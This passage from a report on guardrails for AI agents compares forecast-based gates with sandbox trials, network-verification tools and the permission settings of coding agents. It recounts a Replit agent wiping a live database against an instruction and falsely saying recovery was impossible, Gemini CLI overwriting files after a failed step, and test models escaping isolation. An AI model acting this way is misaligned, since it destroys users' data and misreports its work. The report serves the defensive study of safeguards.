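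The explanation seems to have helped the agent complete tasks instead, since completion fell by 10.5 points without it. If the gate blocks a report, an agent that learns the report contains personal details can remove them and publish the rest, while one that learns only that the workspace contains folders has to guess what was wrong and may give up. GLM also had higher safety and lower completion without the explanation. For Gemini, irrelevant text lowered both scores, so in that case the content of the explanation did contribute to safety.

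The inverted prediction gave the highest safety score of the five conditions because it stopped most of the work, even though its verdicts were wrong whenever the original ones were right. Gemini's inverted run was more extreme, scoring 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing, so comparing guardrails requires both scores.

Some of the gain from normal predictions may also come from obstruction, but probably not most of it for Qwen. The normal gate raised safety by 8.3 points and lowered completion by 1.2, while the inverted gate raised safety by 13.3 points and lowered completion by 70. Indiscriminate blocking seems unlikely to improve safety with as little loss of completion as the normal gate. However, any interruption might make the agent reconsider, whichever action the gate blocks. Researchers could test this by blocking the same share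 of actions at random and requesting a revision as usual. None of the conditions does this, because the gate keeps the original verdicts in most of them and reverses them in the inverted one.

### Sandbox results compared with learned predictions

The sandbox condition comes closest to a direct comparison of prediction and testing, because the agent, tasks and gate stay the same and only the source of the feedback changes. The paper's main text reports the result only for Qwen. The two methods are nearly equal on safety, but the sandbox is worse on task completion. An appendix reports the same experiment with two other agents.

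| Agent (safety / completion) | No prediction | Learned prediction | Sandbox result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

For Qwen and GLM, the safety scores with sandbox runs and with predictions differ by less than one point, which is smaller than the spread between the three Qwen runs without predictions. For Gemini, the sandbox scores about ten points higher on safety and slightly higher on completion. The Qwen result alone would suggest that accurate feedback brings no benefit, but the Gemini result contradicts that.

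The difference may come from the quality of the predictions being replaced. Gemini's own forecasts had raised its safety score by less than three points, so there was much to gain from better ones. Qwen's forecasts had already raised its score by eight points, and GLM's by ten. If most of these two models' remaining violations had causes other than poor forecasts, correcting the forecast of the next step would change little.

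All three agents still committed some violations. Zhao and colleagues see this as a gap between prediction and action, in which the agent does not use a correct result in its later decisions. That may be part of the explanation, but the sandbox check is also limited because it runs one action at a time and judges the result with the checks available at that moment. Suppose an agent copies a customer's record into a working file, which the rules allow, and later attaches the file to a message without opening it. The test of the first step finds nothing wrong, and the test of the second catches the problem only if one of the checks looks inside attachments. Otherwise, the agent breaks a rule without having ignored any warning.

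In one of the paper's household cases, the guardrail failed even though the agent tried to follow its advice. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the agent tried to follow the predictor's advice to switch the strip off, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was the core of the task. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check. The agent had used the first forecast correctly, but the second was wrong because the danger had not changed.

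The comparison also favors the sandbox in one respect, because the digital tasks take place inside a benchmark and the copy can contain the whole environment, which a copy of a user's computer cannot. However, the sandbox here checked only single steps. A check of the whole task, like Cordon's, could catch the copied customer record because it would connect the file to the outgoing message.

A stronger experiment would therefore compare a long-range forecast with a trial run of the whole remaining task, using the same agents and harms that appear several steps later. Sandboxes that save and restore a machine in milliseconds make such trials practical for short tasks. The experimenters would still need to run each condition several times, because with one run per agent they couldn't tell a real two-point difference from chance.

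## Evidence from systems in use

Engineers who manage servers and networks checked the effects of changes in advance long before AI agents could make them. Some of their tools list the planned changes for a person to approve. Others calculate how a network would behave, or run the devices' own software in a copy of the network. Commercial coding agents rely more on access limits and user approval, and some agents have still destroyed data.

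### Printing a plan before changing servers

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, databases and other infrastructure to match a configuration in which an engineer describes what should exist. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the `plan` command reads the current state of the real objects, compares it with the configuration, and lists the actions that should make them match, without carrying them out.

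Suppose the configuration specifies three web servers and two exist. The plan lists one server to create. If the engineer has also deleted the description of a database from the configuration file by mistake, the plan lists that database for destruction, and the engineer can correct the file before anything changes.

Terraform's prediction is much easier than a world model's, because Terraform predicts its own next actions from rules its developers wrote. The plan does not cover how those actions will affect other systems. It shows that a database will be deleted, but not that an accounting program outside the configuration reads from it every night. Cordon's list of altered files also leaves out the effects of those changes on other systems.

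Terraform's "apply" command normally makes a new plan and asks for approval before acting. An engineer can also save a plan and apply that exact file later. This would suit an AI agent, because a person could approve the saved plan and the agent could not then swap in other actions. The real system can still change before the plan is applied, so HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again first. Users can make planning faster by skipping Terraform's initial read of the real objects, but the plan may then be incomplete or wrong.

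The manual describes how planning works and gives no count of the mistakes it has caught. Network researchers have published more about results.

### Calculating how a network will behave

The routers in a computer network pass packets of data to one another. Each router has a configuration file, and routers exchange information about which addresses they can reach, so a change to one file can redirect traffic in other parts of the network. In 2014 a configuration error cut off all customers of the American internet provider Time Warner for over an hour.

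*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) presented Batfish, a program that derives a network's behaviour from its configuration files. Batfish first translates the files into a common form. Given which links are working and which routes the neighbouring networks announce, it then calculates where each router would send each kind of packet. Finally, it searches for a packet that breaks a rule and traces it back to the lines of configuration responsible.

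In one of their examples, a customer's network connects to two routers, and the second router's list of permitted addresses omits one of the customer's address blocks. Traffic still arrives through the first router, so nobody notices the omission until that router fails and the block loses its connection.

To find such faults, Batfish compares the working network E with a version E′ in which one link has failed. Write A_E(H, S) for the statement that a packet with header H, sent from router S, gets through in environment E. The rule is

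for every H and S: if A_E(H, S), then A_E′(H, S)

Fogel and colleagues used Batfish to test 199 single failures in one university's network and 279 in another's. The tests left out packets addressed to the failed link. Because the rules of routing are known, they could use Batfish, without disconnecting any real links, to examine a harm that might have taken years to appear.

| Rule | Violations found | Confirmed as undesired | Fixed |
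|---|---|---|---|
| First university: all paths treat a packet alike | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| First university: traffic survives one failure | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| First university: no other network can receive a customer's traffic | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| Second university: all paths treat a packet alike | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Second university: traffic survives one failure | 77 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 191 | 119 | 33 |

In one case, someone had mistyped the name of a filter. The router accepted everything when a filter was missing, so one department could have diverted traffic meant for the others. The operators confirmed the error and fixed it.

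All these faults were in configurations already in use, so the study shows that Batfish finds real errors but not that it stopped any before deployment. The operators already knew about 54 of the 55 violations in the third row. They left many confirmed problems unfixed because the repair was complicated, needed new equipment or might have broken something else.

Many of the 72 violations that the operators did not call undesired occurred where the network had no backup on purpose, often because a second link would cost too much. Batfish had correctly predicted the effect of a failure in these cases, but only the operators could judge whether it mattered. Others came from a wrong assumption in Batfish about how virtual networks use physical connections.

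Fogel and colleagues claim that Batfish raises no false alarms and misses no violations, provided that the routers behave as their configuration files specify, the operator supplies the right environments, and Batfish supports every feature in those files.

### Batfish after eight years

*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that many large enterprises use Batfish, some to check changes before deployment. One engineer was changing how a network connected to its provider and expected to edit two devices. Batfish showed that the change would not work as intended, because routing rules on other devices interfered. After several more attempts, the engineer found that ten devices needed editing, and said Batfish had saved days of frustration.

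This is the clearest account of a prediction improving a real change before anyone made it, but it is a single anecdote from the tool's developers, who worked at a company built around Batfish. They give no count of prevented outages. Such a count would be hard to produce because nobody knows which faulty changes an engineer would have caught anyway.

In 2015, Batfish needed almost four hours to calculate how the first university's network would forward traffic. The 2023 version did this step about 1,500 times faster, so an organisation could run Batfish on every change.

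Most of the errors in Batfish's model came from router behaviour that no manual describes, such as what a router does with announcements when its configuration names a filter that does not exist. Differences between versions of the routers' software, which engineers commonly blame for such errors, were rarely the cause. To find undocumented behaviour, Batfish's developers set up unusual configurations in an emulator that runs real router software and compare the results with the model's. Brown and colleagues write that a model with bugs can still find serious configuration errors, because some checks, such as whether two devices have the same address, depend little on the details of routing.

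Batfish's developers also had trouble with alarms that were technically correct. If an engineer asks whether all traffic from one computer reaches a service, Batfish can report packets with forged sender addresses, which the network rightly drops. A long list of such packets can hide a real fault, so Batfish now limits its search to plausible traffic unless the user asks for more.

In a less favourable study from outside the project, *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 network engineers. Two thirds had heard of network verification, but only 30% had tried to use it. The team, mostly at Google, also interviewed ten others, of whom two had tried it in production and none was using it at the time. The samples are small, and the team recruited people through forums and personal contacts.

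Their own trial, which is harder to dismiss, gave Batfish 1,500 configurations from production routers. All of them used features that Batfish did not support, so it could not read any of them completely enough to continue. This failure was at least obvious, whereas a language model asked to predict the effect of the same files would probably have produced an answer for each one, and the operator would have had to find out separately which were wrong.

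### Running the routers' own software

An emulated network runs the router manufacturers' own software on ordinary servers, so it doesn't need a model of each router. This makes it closer to an isolated copy than to the tool emulators described earlier. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system for Microsoft's cloud network. The system loads production configurations into router software running in containers and virtual machines, where engineers try planned changes with their usual tools. Liu and colleagues report that Microsoft's engineers used it daily and found many problems that could have caused significant outages. As with Batfish, this account of the system's successes comes from its developers.

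Running real software can expose faults that a model of correct behaviour leaves out. Krentsel and colleagues describe an outage in which one manufacturer's router sent an unusual but valid announcement, and another manufacturer's routing software crashed while reading it. Batfish simulates routers that do what their configurations specify, so it could not have predicted the crash. An emulation containing both products might have predicted it if the test had included that announcement.

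The copy is still incomplete. Software replaces the forwarding chips in physical routers, and starting an emulated network can take tens of minutes. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, who built the emulator Crescent for ByteDance, examined past incidents and found it difficult to identify a safe boundary for the emulated network. They chose to emulate part of the network, relying on the repeated structure of data centres to decide which part. The test can miss a fault that depends on a device outside the boundary.

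Krentsel and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their prototype emulates the changed network by running the manufacturers' software until the routes settle. It then extracts the resulting forwarding tables and gives them to Batfish's checking program, which searches for any packet that breaks a rule. In early tests, the prototype handled changes that Batfish could not read and exposed errors in Batfish's model.

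The operator of an AI agent could likewise run a command in a copy of the system and then check whether the resulting state breaks any rules. This works only for effects that have an exact definition, as a packet's arrival does.

### How coding agents are restricted

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around an agent's language model its harness, and treats sandboxing and human approval as separate parts of the harness's design. Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, have both.

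In Codex, a sandbox setting determines which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. An approval setting determines when the agent must ask for approval. With the usual settings for a project under version control, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network.

Claude Code normally reads a project's files without asking, but asks before it edits a file or runs a command that might change something. Users can approve specific commands in advance. They can also turn on a sandbox, where the operating system limits a command's changes to the project folder and its network traffic to approved addresses. Commands that stay within these limits can then run without a prompt.

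None of these controls predicts consequences. A sandbox limits the damage any command can do, and an approval prompt leaves the prediction to the user. In the Python example, either agent's sandbox would stop a command from replacing the system's interpreter, which is outside the project folder. The agent could then ask the user to let it run the command without the sandbox. The user would see the command and perhaps a reason for it, but not a warning that the package manager depends on the old version.

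In March 2026, Anthropic added an automatic mode to Claude Code, in which a separate model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it considers dangerous. This mode is closer to the guardrails in the experiments. The reviewer counts as a reactive guardrail here because it judges the action without describing the state that would follow, although it may well consider likely consequences when it judges.

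These sandboxes also differ from isolated copies because an agent working in the real project folder changes the real files. Claude Code saves earlier versions of files it changes with its editing tools, and the user can restore them. This feature does not cover changes made by shell commands, so if a script deletes a folder, the user may be unable to recover it this way. The research systems for staging and rollback were designed to cover shell commands as well.

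### Two cases of destroyed data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

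In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to move the files from one folder into a new one. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. Each move then gave a file the name of the missing folder and overwrote the file moved before it.

The table gives inferences from these accounts. Nobody reran either case with the safeguard in place.

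| Safeguard | Replit | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Probably enough, if the forecast identified the database as live and a gate enforced it | Doubtful, because a predictor that read the agent's history might also assume that the folder existed |
| Isolated copy | Enough, if the copy had its own database and someone checked it afterwards | Enough, if someone compared the files before and after |
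| Staging | Enough, if the database change stayed unconfirmed until a person had reviewed it | Enough, if a reviewer noticed the missing files in the list of changes |

A forecast given only as advice might not have helped in the Replit case, since the agent had already ignored a direct instruction. A simpler measure, denying the agent permission to change the live database, would probably have prevented the wipe even without a forecast. Replit's announced separation of databases follows this approach.

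Access limits would not have saved Gupta's files, because his request required the agent to move them. The agent wrongly assumed that the new folder existed, and a more careful forecast based on the same assumption would have repeated the mistake. Checking for the folder before the first move would have prevented the loss. Running the moves in a copy has an advantage over forecasting here, because the folder would be missing in the copy too and the files would visibly disappear.

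Both cases are known because the owners of the data wrote about them publicly. Many people who lose a few files probably tell nobody, and a company may have reasons to keep a larger loss private. The number of uneventful actions is also unknown. Ten such losses would be a rate of one in a million if agents had taken 10 million actions, but one in a billion if they had taken 10 billion. The reports therefore cannot show how dangerous agents are on average or whether the danger is growing.

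Published cases also can't show how well safeguards work. When a sandbox blocks a destructive command, the user usually has nothing to report, so most published cases involve agents whose safeguards were missing or failed. They provide little evidence of how often the same safeguards succeeded. A single case can establish that a certain kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, and sometimes which safeguard would have interrupted it.

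### Tests that reached real systems

An isolated copy protects the real system only while the isolation holds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached the systems of real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. Those tests evaluated the models' abilities rather than rehearsing a user's next command, but both uses depend on keeping the trial separate from the outside world.

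As with the data losses, the disclosures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't include the number of tests that stayed isolated. They also leave out any escapes that nobody detected. But they do show that well-resourced developers can be wrong about whether a test is isolated.

Testing a command in a copy that still has access to the live database can delete the data. If a world model wrongly predicts that the command is harmless, damage occurs only if the command later runs. This weakens one of the main arguments for real runs over predictions.

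The risk also grows with the number of trials. An agent that tries ten commands in copies and keeps the best has run nine it would not otherwise have run, and these may include the most destructive ones. If each trial had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting the real system, the chance of at least one trial doing so would be about 1% for ten trials and 10% for 100. An operator can reduce the danger by keeping live passwords and real customer data out of the copy, and by predicting which commands are most dangerous and rejecting them before any are run.
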